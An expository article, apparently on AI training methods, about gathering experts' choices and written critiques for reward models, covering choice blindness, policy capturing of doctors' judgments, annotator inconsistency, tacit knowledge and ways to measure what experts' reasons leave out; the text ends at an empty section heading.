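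Participants were 8 percentage points more likely to notice the swap for each extra correct answer on a short financial quiz. But those who already had a pension were 25 points less likely to notice, perhaps because the task interested them less. When participants missed the swap, 62% of their explanations described the original fund and 20% contradicted it.

Knowledge of the subject probably helps, but attention matters too. The senior doctor would probably notice if a form listed Note A as her choice, because she cares about the missing restart plan, but she might well miss a swap between two equally good notes.

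### Whether asking for a reason changes the choice

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 college students to rate strawberry jams and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with the experts than students who only rated them. In a second experiment, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course, much like filling in a rubric. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

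One explanation is that people give too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. A student may find a jam's texture easier to describe than its taste, and then rate the jam on texture. The doctor could likewise talk herself into preferring Note A because "it has every section" is easy to write and defend.

These students were not specialists, however. A doctor who has explained clinical decisions for 20 years has better words for what she notices, so analyzing her reasons may distort her choice less. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also concede that a changed preference is not necessarily worse, since it may be better informed and less impulsive.

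That possibility is the basis for the opposite claim, that requiring reasons makes annotators more careful. The doctor has to find a fault before she can name it, and while looking for it she may discover that her first impression was wrong. Accountability, the expectation of having to defend a judgment to someone else, could add to this effect, but it could also push her toward the choice a reviewer is least likely to question.

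These experiments support the claim only indirectly. McLaughlin and Somerville found that each extra minute spent on a portfolio raised the chance of noticing a swap by 4 percentage points. But those participants chose to take longer, and people who slow down only because they have to give a reason may not benefit as much. Wu's workers had to explain half of their choices and still agreed with the existing labels only slightly more often than chance. Without a comparison group that gave no reasons, we can't tell whether explaining helped them.

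### Judgments that change anyway

Some judgments are unstable whether or not anyone asks for a reason. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where one person rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of these pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the figure was 36%, though some of those pairs differed in meaning. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one at 100 and the other at 0.

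Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such scores can have different causes, which call for different remedies. An annotator may have no opinion, may form one on the spot from whatever seems important at the time, or may misread the task. They classified 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and attributed 57% to having no real opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. Because they chose only inconsistent cases, these percentages don't measure how common the causes are in ratings generally. The researchers also had no written reasons from the annotators, so they had to infer the causes from the content and the scores.

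Inconsistent annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look very consistent, while someone who makes finer distinctions has more room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

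These ratings came from ordinary annotators, often on contested questions, so experts judging a clear error should be more consistent. Written reasons can also reveal a problem that repeat ratings miss. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may rate consistently, and only their explanations will show that they are judging different things.

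### Collecting choices and reasons

When a choice will train a reward model, collecting it before the reasons is safest. The doctor picks a note, the form saves her choice, and she then explains it with both notes still on the screen. If writing changes her mind, she can record a new choice without replacing the first. When developers mainly want a good correction, she can write the critique first, since the analysis may help her find faults.

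The explanation should come right after the choice. In *This is the person you selected* (2014), people identified a face and were then shown a different one as if they had chosen it. They missed about a third of these swaps when they saw the wrong face immediately, but 68% when they saw it 48 hours later.

Asking for the choice before the reasons doesn't remove every influence, because an expert who expects to explain herself may read differently from the start. Developers can measure this by randomly assigning experts to choose without explaining, to choose and then explain, or to explain before choosing. Each expert should keep to one arrangement for a whole batch. If the batch includes pairs with a known better answer, such as two pieces of code where one has a hidden bug, developers can also test whether explaining makes experts more accurate.

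#### Swap tests

Developers can then swap a small share of the choices, perhaps 5%, before asking for the reason. The form should show only the answer the expert supposedly chose, both for these items and for some unaltered ones, so that the swaps don't stand out. Every page needs a button for reporting an error, because many people in the experiment by Grassi and colleagues noticed swaps but kept quiet. At the end, the experts can pick out the items they think someone altered.

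Experts should agree in advance to occasional tests of this kind and learn afterwards which items were swapped. A general warning need not spoil the test. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, warnings helped people notice swaps sooner but not more often.

Reasons written after a swap should stay out of the training data. Any later judgments of the same pair should also stay out, because in research Wu cites, a swap changed what people chose afterwards.

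At this rate, an expert who judges 200 pairs would see ten swaps. If she reports seven, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 40% to 89%, which is too wide a range to rank experts. If ten experts together reported 70 of 100 swaps, the range for the group's detection rate would be narrower, roughly 60% to 78%.

#### Repeat judgments

Experts should also judge some pairs again a few weeks later, with the answers in the opposite order. This will show whether an expert tends to pick whichever answer is on the right, as people did with the stockings.

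Some disagreement between the two rounds is normal. If an expert would choose Note B with probability $p$ each time, and her two judgments are independent, the chance that she makes the same choice twice is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An expert repeats 82% of her choices when $p = 0.9$ but only 58% when $p = 0.7$, so an expert with an 82% repeat rate may have quite firm preferences.

Repeats are most useful for close pairs. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set, the reward model learned almost nothing if those labels were on the closest pairs, but lost little if they were on the clearest pairs.

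#### Reading the results

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| She reports the swap | She remembers her choice or checks the screen | Keep her other reasons |
| She misses it, but her reason fits her original choice | She wrote from memory, or noticed and said nothing | Keep her other reasons and make errors easier to report |
| Her reason fits the swapped answer | She can justify either answer | Use her reasons as comments on the answers, not as a record of how she chose |
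| Her reason fits either answer | She has no clear preference, or is rushing | Ask for a specific detail, or allow "no clear reason" |
| She reverses her choice on a repeat, with a good reason each time | The pair is close | Keep both reasons and record the pair as a near tie |

One swap is too few to judge anyone by, so the third and fourth rows should apply only when the pattern recurs.

An expert can also report every swap and still be wrong about why she made her choice. The people who picked the stockings on the right would surely have objected if the interviewer had handed them a red pair instead, but they would still have denied that position mattered. Finding such influences requires many judgments from the same expert and a statistical comparison of her choices with the reasons she gives.

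## Comparing stated reasons with what drives the choices

An expert may mention the restart plan in every comment and still choose notes largely because they are short. A statistical model of many judgments can reveal this by estimating how much each feature affects the choices.

Psychologists call this method policy capturing, where "policy" means a person's usual way of weighing cues, not the task model. Researchers long used "judgment analysis" as a synonym, according to the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022).

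### Capturing an expert's weights

The procedure has five steps.

1. Researchers choose the cues they want to test.
2. They build many cases in which the cues vary independently of each other.
3. The expert judges every case, usually on a scale such as 0 to 100, and judges some cases twice.
4. The researchers fit a separate regression to each expert's judgments. It produces the captured weights, which show how much each cue affected them.
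5. They ask the expert how much each cue mattered, for example from 0 to 10. These are the stated weights, which they compare with the captured ones.

The regression finds the weights that best reproduce the expert's ratings:

$$Y = b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + \dots + b_kX_k + e$$

Here $Y$ is her rating of a case, $X_1$ to $X_k$ are the values of the $k$ cues, $b_1$ to $b_k$ are their weights, $b_0$ is a constant, and $e$ is the part of the rating that the cues don't explain.

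Suppose the doctor rates a batch of discharge notes from 0 to 100. The regression starts at 50 points, adds 20 for a restart plan and 5 for warning signs, and subtracts 8 for every hundred words. Note A has 400 words and includes the warning signs but no plan, so its predicted rating is 50 + 5 − 32 = 23. Note B has 200 words and includes a plan but no warning signs, so its predicted rating is 50 + 20 − 16 = 54. B gains 20 points over A for the plan and 16 for being shorter. If the doctor's comments mention only the plan, they leave out length, which accounts for almost half of the points in B's favor.

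Cues are measured in different units, so researchers usually standardize the weights. They multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its cue and divide by the standard deviation of the ratings. Suppose half the notes have a plan, half have warning signs, and the standard deviations are 100 words for note length and 20 points for the doctor's ratings. The standardized weights are then 0.50 for the plan, −0.40 for length and 0.125 for warning signs. If the cues vary independently, together they explain about 43% of the variation in her ratings.

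Some of the other 57% would come from cues missing from the regression, and some from inconsistency, which no set of weights can predict. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) reports that when people rate the same cases twice, their two sets of ratings typically correlate at around 0.7.

The method also works when experts pick the better of two answers. The regression then uses the differences between the answers' cues. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of its cues. Each choice gives less information than a rating, so the expert has to judge more cases.

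### How many cases it takes

With too few cases, the captured weights are mostly noise. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off, is roughly

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{(m-k-1)(1-R_X^2)}}$$

for a standardized weight. Here $m$ is the number of cases, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the ratings that the cues explain, and $R_X^2$ is the share of the variation in this one cue that the other cues explain. By convention, a weight is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

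If the doctor rated 40 notes, the standard error would be about 0.13. The weight of 0.50 for the restart plan would be clearly significant, but the 0.125 for warning signs would not. She would have to rate nearly 300 notes to give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting it.

Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, shows that a cue may have been used even if its weight isn't statistically significant, though researchers often count such cues as unused. In an example with 6 cues and 30 cases, a cue's weight of 0.295 wasn't significant, even though it was larger than many weights in real studies. If that was the cue's true weight, a study of this size had only a 42% chance of detecting it.

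Correlated cues make the estimates less precise. If notes with a restart plan are nearly always longer, with a correlation of 0.9 between plan and length, then $R_X^2$ is at least 0.81, and the doctor has to rate more than five times as many notes to get weights as precise as with uncorrelated cues. With fewer notes, the regression may attribute the effect of length to the plan, or the reverse.

A 1978 study of seven livestock judges shows how hard it can be to tell the effects of correlated cues from those of too few cases. The judges seemed to use about ten cues when they rated 128 descriptions of pigs whose features varied independently, but only about one when they rated eight photographs twice each. The original researchers attributed the difference to the natural correlations between a pig's features. Beckstead points out that 16 judgments were also far too few, and that many cues were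 more strongly related to the ratings of the photographs than to those of the descriptions.

Varying the cues independently solves the statistical problem but can produce odd cases, such as a patient with severe heart failure whose only medicine is a vitamin. Developers can remove impossible combinations and accept some correlation, but they should then be careful about comparing standardized weights between different sets of cases. In *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982), 14 people judged cases under three patterns of correlation between the cues. Their standardized weights changed with the pattern, but their raw weights did not change significantly.

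How important a cue seems also depends on how much it varies within the batch. If every note is between 190 and 210 words long, length will seem to have little effect on a doctor's choices, even if the doctor hates long notes.

### What family doctors said and what they used

The clearest demonstration with real experts is a study of family doctors near Plymouth, England. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues asked 35 of them to consider 130 imaginary patients with high cholesterol. A computer showed 13 cues for each patient, including cholesterol level, diabetes, smoking and attitude to treatment. The doctors clicked on a line from 0% to 100% to show how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The researchers generated the cues at random, and no two cues had a correlation above 0.20.

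Afterwards, each doctor went through the cues with an interviewer, saying whether each one had made them more or less likely to prescribe and rating its influence from 0 to 10. In the table, a minus sign means the cue made them less likely to prescribe. Captured weights are available for 33 doctors and stated weights for 34.

| Cue | Median stated weight | Average captured weight | Doctors significantly more likely to prescribe | Doctors significantly less likely to prescribe |
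|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 9 | 0.38 | 31 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 7 | 0.15 | 20 | 2 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7 | 0.06 | 7 | 0 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 6 | 0.09 | 6 | 0 |
| Patient wants treatment | 6 | 0.17 | 16 | 0 |
| Smoking | −3.5 | −0.09 | 3 | 11 |
| Patient's personality | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | 0 |

Of the 34 doctors, 31 said that a family history made them more likely to prescribe, but it significantly influenced only 7 doctors in the expected direction. Diabetes had the same median stated weight as family history but significantly influenced 20 doctors in the expected direction.

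When doctors said that a cue had made no difference, its captured weight was usually close to zero, but when they said that a cue had mattered a lot, its weight could be large or close to zero. This evidence suggests that a statement like "I ignored the patient's personality" is more trustworthy than one like "I considered the family history".

A denial deserves this trust only if the cue was plainly part of the case, unlike the position of the stockings in the consumer survey. The doctors answered questions about medical and social facts they had read on a screen. The study didn't test whether the order of the cases or a cue's position on the screen had influenced them.

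The doctors' comments about smoking show what written reasons could add to the weights. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, yet 19 doctors said they were less likely to treat smokers and 11 said they were more likely to. Some of the 19 thought treating cholesterol was a waste of money while the patient kept smoking. Others would withhold the drug to pressure the patient to quit, or saw no point in helping people who wouldn't help themselves. A regression gives all these doctors a similar negative weight, although the first reason is a medical judgment that evidence could overturn and the last is a moral one.

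### Whether the doctors lacked insight

Evans and colleagues concluded that the doctors knew which risk factors mattered but couldn't combine so many in their heads. In her thesis on the same doctors, Harries found that stated and captured weights had an average correlation of 0.66. Stated weights explained 21% of the variation in a typical doctor's judgments, compared with 42% for captured weights. Captured weights had an advantage because they were fitted to those same judgments by regression, but Harries cites other studies in which they also did better on new cases.

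Some psychologists doubt that such gaps show poor self-knowledge. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two estimates, one from a regression and one from an interview, and that either could be wrong. Rakow was commenting on a review by Newell and Shanks, who argue that many claims about unconscious influences rest on poor tests of awareness. They say a fair test must measure awareness of the information that actually guided the decision and be sensitive enough to detect everything the person knows.

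#### Problems with the captured weights

Beckstead's criticism applies to the count of 7 doctors. With 130 cases, 13 cues and an $R^2$ of 0.42, each weight has a standard error of about 0.07, so it had to reach about 0.14 to be significant. If all 33 doctors had given family history a true weight of 0.10, the test would have detected it in only about 9 of them. Many of the doctors who seemed to ignore family history may therefore have used it a little.

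A mismatch still appears in the average weights, which don't depend on the significance test. The doctors rated diabetes and family history as equally important, but diabetes had two and a half times the captured weight.

A regression of this kind also assumes that a cue has the same effect in every case. The doctor with the discharge notes may care about a restart plan only when the patient has heart failure. If few patients have it, the plan will have a small average weight, and she will seem to exaggerate when she calls it crucial. Harries tested whether conditional rules like this could explain the family doctors' overstatements and concluded that they didn't.

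#### Recognizing one's own weights

People may know how they judge but be bad at turning that knowledge into numbers. To test this, Reilly and Doherty (1989) showed students the captured weights of several people and asked them to pick out their own. Seven of 11 succeeded, as did 35 of 77 in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). Both results were much better than chance, and the researchers wrote of "an astonishing degree of insight" after the first study.

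Beckstead questions how much insight the students needed to find their own weights. The researchers had replaced every nonsignificant weight with a zero, and most of the students said they had looked at the zeros to find theirs. A stricter or looser significance test would have produced different zeros. But remembering which cues you ignored is still a form of self-knowledge, and it is consistent with the family doctors' accurate denials.

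In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), Harries, Evans and Dennis tested whether the family doctors could recognize their own weights. According to Harries's thesis, about ten months after the original task, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of captured weights, one of them their own, and picked three that might be theirs. A doctor guessing at random would include their own chart 25% of the time. For the cholesterol drugs, 17 of 30 doctors included their own chart. When the charts showed stated weights instead, 18 of 30 did. In a similar task on preventing migraine, 12 of 30 did so with each kind of chart.

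The doctors evidently knew something about how they judged. But those who recognized their captured weights were not significantly better at stating them, so recognition may depend on a few distinctive features. For example, a doctor who remembers judging smokers unusually harshly can pick out the right chart without knowing how much weight they gave family history.

#### Reasons as a record of attention

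Stated weights may describe what experts look at more than what they use. In another of Harries's experiments, 30 of the doctors judged patients again, with each piece of information hidden until they chose to see it. Harries left out 11 doctors whose captured weights had changed since the first task or whose judgments the regression fit poorly. For the other 19, stated weights had an average correlation of 0.65 with how often they looked at each piece of information and 0.46 with how much it influenced them.

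Part of that difference may be statistical. Researchers can count exactly how often a doctor looks at a cue, but they have to estimate its influence, and errors in the estimate lower the correlation. Still, a doctor could easily confuse how often she looks at a cue with how much it influences her. If she checks every patient's family history, she will remember doing so, even if what she reads seldom changes her decision.

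If this is right, experts' reasons are better at teaching a model what to check than how much weight to give each finding. The doctors tended to exaggerate the importance of the same cues, and no doctor did so noticeably more than the others. Developers therefore probably can't solve the problem by recruiting only the most self-aware experts.

### What people reward in chatbot answers

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares stated and actual preferences in PRISM, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, whereas the family doctors saw cases built for research. In PRISM, 1,396 crowdworkers first rated how important it was for an AI model's answers to be factual, creative, safe, helpful and so on, then held a median of six conversations each. At the start of a conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant scored every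 answer. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

The researchers measured 12 features of each answer, seven of them meant to match the qualities in the survey. For example, they estimated how factual and informative an answer was by counting its numbers and capitalized words. They then compared answers to the same message, so differences between topics and between generous and harsh raters couldn't affect the result.

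Length had the strongest link with the scores, although the survey did not ask about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, all else being equal. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and language typical of refusals subtracted 2.14.

Participants who said they cared more about a quality did not, on average, give noticeably more weight to the text feature meant to match it. Most of the text features were poor measures, so this is weak evidence that people don't know what they want. The count of numbers and capitalized words, for example, had almost no relationship with how factual people thought an answer was.

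Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how people perceived each model, by averaging other participants' ratings of how factual, creative or safe its answers seemed. People who put more priority on a quality did give higher scores to models that others saw as strong in it. A one-standard-deviation increase in priority added 0.93 points to the effect of that quality. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality.

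This supports Rakow's warning, because insight that seemed absent under one measure appeared modest under the other. However, some of the improvement may come from averaging, since the perception ratings average many people's views and are therefore more reliable than the text features, which each come from a single answer.

#### Specific requests

Participants could also comment on each conversation in their own words, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. These requests did match their scores, with people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarding length less and those who had asked for longer ones rewarding it more. This held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. They estimated that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would be roughly indifferent to length.

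The search program found only about a fifth of these requests, and roughly a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms. The requests had no detectable link with scores in the same conversation, perhaps because they were reactions to the particular answers on the screen.

Participants also rated how much each quality had contributed to their choice. These ratings were strongly related to how good they thought the answer was on that quality, but barely related to measurements of the text itself. Developers who read "I chose it because it was informative" are learning about the participant's impression, which may have come from the answer's length. Participants gave both sets of ratings on the same form, so they may also have tried to make them agree.

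Six conversations were far too few to estimate one person's weights. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Their simulations showed that this would happen even if people had stable preferences. Developers who want to check an individual expert need many more judgments from her.

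### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of moral judgments, found another kind of overstatement. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as the years of life they would gain and the number of children they supported. Each session had 60 choices, and participants who finished all five sessions then scored and ranked the features by how much they had influenced their choices.

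Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices and used Shapley values, a way of dividing a model's predictions among its inputs, to estimate how important each feature was. The gap between stated and estimated importance was largest for people who answered most consistently. These people relied on very few features but still described several as important.

The differences between groups were borderline significant for the scores and not significant when participants ranked the features. The scoring method may have caused some of the gap. Scoring eight features one by one encourages people to give each some credit, while ranking requires them to put most features below the top. Even so, consistent choices don't guarantee an accurate account of the reasons.

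Participants also changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time, on average, and more often when the trade-offs were harder.

### From crowdworkers to experts

Experts probably share the tendency to claim too many influences, since the family doctors showed it in their own field. Harries notes that experience may make it worse, because practiced judgments become automatic.

The strong preference for length is less likely to carry over. Half the PRISM answers had 57 words or fewer, so a longer one often contained something useful. A senior doctor who reads dozens of full-page notes may prefer shorter ones. Developers have to measure this preference for their own experts and kind of text.

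The advantage of specific requests over general priorities seems more likely to apply, though nobody has tested it with specialists judging AI answers. A critique such as "B tells the family doctor when to restart the furosemide" is closer to a request for a shorter answer than to a high score for "helpfulness", because developers can find the detail in the text and check it against the specialist's other choices. They can encourage such reasons by asking the specialist what she would change in the note.

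#### Testing a suspected influence

Developers don't need a study with hundreds of cases to test each cue. If they suspect that length is swaying the doctor, they can take 40 notes, shorten each without removing any information, and have her rate both versions several weeks apart. Any consistent difference in her ratings must come from length or from something that changed with it, such as readability. The same approach works for headings, tone or the order of the sections.

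For a wider check, developers can record the main cues in every pair of notes the expert judges during ordinary work, and add some pairs that separate cues that usually occur together. They should ask how much weight she gave each cue only after she has finished judging, because a list of cues could change what she looks for.

#### When reasons and choices disagree

A stated reason can be a better guide for training than the choice itself, even if it didn't drive that choice. Family history is a risk factor for heart disease, but a reward model trained only on the doctors' prescribing decisions would learn to give it little weight. The model would learn from their stated reasons that it matters. The doctors also agreed with each other more in their stated reasons than in their decisions. Harries used each doctor's weights to predict judgments of the same patients and found that agreement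 between doctors, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.62 for predictions from stated weights and 0.46 for predictions from captured weights.

Doctors can agree on the stated weights and still be wrong, because those who learned from the same textbooks would share the textbooks' mistakes. Their stated weights also make nearly every factor look important. For medical risk, developers can take the list of relevant factors from the experts and get the weights from studies of patients. Evans and colleagues made a similar recommendation for doctors, who they thought needed clear guidelines and tools for calculating risk.

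Many judgments have no such outside standard. If the doctor's comments praise thorough notes but her ratings favor short ones, developers can show her some examples and ask whether she stands by the comments or the ratings. She may say that thoroughness matters more and that she was tired, or that a busy family doctor won't read a full page. Developers can add the second answer to her critiques as a new reason. They should mark that she gave it after seeing her results, because it could be plausible without being what drove her ratings.

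## Estimating how much of the judgment stays unwritten

A regression can test only the cues that someone thought to measure. A senior doctor may also respond to features of a discharge note that neither she nor the researchers have named, and she will leave those out of her critiques however carefully she writes. Developers can estimate how much is missing by checking how well her critiques predict her choices. The right response depends on why she left it out.

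### Why experts leave things out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi opened *The Tacit Dimension* with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can recognize a familiar face among a million others, usually without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that the remark could mean either that we can't tell at the moment or that we can't ever tell.

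Some knowledge stays unwritten only because the expert ran out of time or space. The doctor who wrote "No plan for the furosemide" at the end of a long shift could have explained why it mattered. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) uses the term "concealed knowledge" for both trade secrets and details that journals have no room for.

Experts could state other things with help. The doctor may not realize that a reader needs to be told about something she does, or may not have noticed that she does it, like the surgeons who left out steps until an interviewer asked.

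There may also be knowledge that nobody can put into words. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the work, but it can't judge how much a loaf can vary and still be acceptable, because that depends on the standards of the people around the baker. The doctor may have a similar sense of how much advice a hospital can give a family doctor without sounding condescending.

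In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins defends classifying tacit knowledge by what prevents people from writing it down. Relational tacit knowledge is unsaid for no deep reason, and includes both what the expert had no time to say and what she could say with help. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a group, as the baker's standards do. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but not the collective kind, at least as far as anyone can foresee.

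### Whether some skill is impossible to write down

Polanyi (1962) argues in *Tacit Knowing* that we can describe whatever we attend to directly, but are unsure or ignorant of the details we rely on while attending to something else. When we turn our attention to one of those details, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole. The doctor may form an impression of a note from dozens of small features and lose that impression when she inspects them one by one.

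In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) argues that written rules always depend on unwritten ones. A pupil can memorize the steps for solving an equation, but must also know that $x$ means the same in chalk as in print, that a capital $X$ may mean something different, and that $x$ can have another value in the next equation. A full list of such rules would resemble a list of every past use of $x$, and it still wouldn't settle how to use $x$ in the future.

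This argument is less of a problem when the reader already shares the writer's background. A language model has learned from a great many uses of $x$, so an expert rarely has to explain such things to it.

People also often mistake what nobody has articulated yet for what nobody can articulate. Cyclists can't say how they stay upright, but Polanyi himself gave a formula for it. A cyclist who starts to tip over has to steer into a curve whose radius is

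$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $\alpha$ is the angle of imbalance. Nobody can ride by working this out, but Collins notes that a robot with faster reactions might. The cyclist's inability to explain the skill therefore doesn't show that a machine could never learn it from a written description.

### The laser builders

Collins's best-known evidence comes from laboratories that tried to build a new kind of laser. In 1970, a Canadian defense laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and the following year Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Several of the scientists he spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned people with a working laser, or had taken on someone who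 knew how to build one.

Collins described one of the missing details in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. People who had seen a working laser before building their own mounted a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. Those who had only a circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the connecting lead too long for the laser to work.

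At first, some builders copied the short lead without knowing that it mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether this counts as knowledge, since nobody seems to have known anything about the lead. An expert's work may likewise have good features that she has never noticed. A model could learn them from examples of her work, but she couldn't mention them in a critique.

Written information could also mislead. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, which made it seem that they had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both versions worked.

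Nearly all of this could have been written in a letter. Collins later wrote that much of what the laser builders knew was relational, and some scientists admitted to him that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. The early articles were also written mainly to establish who had built the laser first. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary scientific writing left out essential details, but it gives little reason to think better writing couldn't have included them.

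### Measuring the gap

Developers can test an expert's critiques in much the same way, by checking whether someone who has only the written account can reproduce her judgments.

1. The expert judges a large set of pairs and writes down her reasons. The developers set some of the pairs aside at random as a test.
2. They give an AI model her written reasons and have it predict her choices on the test pairs.
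3. They give a fresh copy of the same model her past choices, without the reasons, and have it predict the same test pairs.
4. They also have the model predict her choices with no information about her, as a baseline.

The gap is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = A_{\text{choices}} - A_{\text{words}}$$

A positive gap suggests that her choices carry information that her words don't.

Developers have to keep what the expert writes separate from her choices. A reason such as "B tells the family doctor when to restart the furosemide" reveals that she chose B, so a model given that reason and the two notes is also given her choice. Developers can avoid this by having her write general instructions for judging the notes that don't refer to particular pairs.

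### Instructions and choices in a lottery experiment

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, ran this comparison with 267 American adults recruited online. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI model that would choose for them. They could still see their earlier choices while writing. They then made 13 new choices themselves. Their pay could depend on the model's choices, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

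| What Claude Opus 4.5 had | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions written by Claude from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The instructions improved accuracy over the baseline by 6 points and the choices by 9, so people wrote down roughly two-thirds of the useful information in their choices. As few as two choices predicted as well as the instructions if they came from the harder problems or from problems designed to reveal common departures from standard economic theory. Two choices between discharge notes would probably give a model much less information, because notes differ in many more ways than lotteries do.

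Claude's instructions nearly closed the gap, so most of the missing information could be put into words. Ellis and Huang conclude that people had trouble articulating their preferences, but some may have made little effort, since they had to spend only a minute on the task. The participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's.

The result also depends on which model writes the instructions. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it reached 71% accuracy with its own instructions, no better than with people's, and 74% with Claude's.

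Individual results varied widely. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the two for the model to use, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance. Asking the doctor whether her critiques cover everything she considers therefore can't replace measuring the gap.

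### How inconsistency affects the gap

Inconsistent judgments make the gap look smaller than it is. If an expert reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of her test choices at random, a predictor with accuracy $A$ drops to

$$A' = A(1-\varepsilon) + (1-A)\varepsilon$$

and the gap shrinks to $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times its true size. Suppose the doctor's past choices would predict 90% of her settled judgments, and her words 80%. If she reverses a fifth of her test choices, the measured accuracies are 74% and 68%, and the gap falls from 10 points to 6.

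Developers can use repeat judgments to correct roughly for an expert's inconsistency. An expert who makes the same choice twice 82% of the time reverses about 10% of her choices, if all the pairs are equally hard, so developers can divide the measured gap by 0.8. But this correction doesn't account for inconsistency in the past choices, which makes them a worse guide to the new ones. A gap near zero may therefore mean that the choices were noisy or too few, and doesn't prove that the written reasons are complete.

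A small gap can also arise by chance. In the lottery experiment, predictions from choices differed from predictions from instructions on a quarter of the new problems. At that rate, a 3-point gap needs about 1,100 test choices to be twice its standard error. Ellis and Huang had nearly 3,500 by pooling everyone's choices, but a single doctor is unlikely to provide enough to measure a small gap.

An unnoticed habit, such as favoring short notes, can widen the gap just as hidden skill can, but nobody would want to teach that habit to a model.

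### Models that beat the experts they copy

A prediction that differs from the expert's choice may even be better than her choice. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had used the results of a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. To estimate how each clinician weighted the questionnaire's 11 scales, Goldberg fitted a regression to that clinician's ratings alone. He then compared the ratings and the regression's predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

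The regressions' predictions had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians. Of the 29 regressions, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians they copied. When Goldberg built each regression from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the others, the regression was still more accurate than the clinician in 72% of the comparisons.

Two formulas show where the difference comes from:

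$$r_{\text{model}} = G R_e$$

$$r_{\text{clinician}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $R_e$ measures how well the best possible regression predicts the diagnoses (0.46). $G$ measures how closely the predictions from the clinician's weights match those from the best weights (0.68 on average). $R_s$ measures how well the regression predicts the clinician's ratings (0.77), and $C$ measures whether the clinician's departures from the regression are in the direction of the correct diagnosis (0.08).

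The regression's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The clinicians lost about 0.07 of this and regained about 0.05 by departing from their usual weights. They therefore had some skill that the regression missed, but their inconsistency outweighed it.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked even better, with a correlation of 0.35. It removed much of the inconsistency and kept the skill that the regressions lost. Developers who can afford several experts can therefore test predictions against the experts' combined judgment, and should also test them against the right answer where it is known.

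### Tests in plant disease and writing

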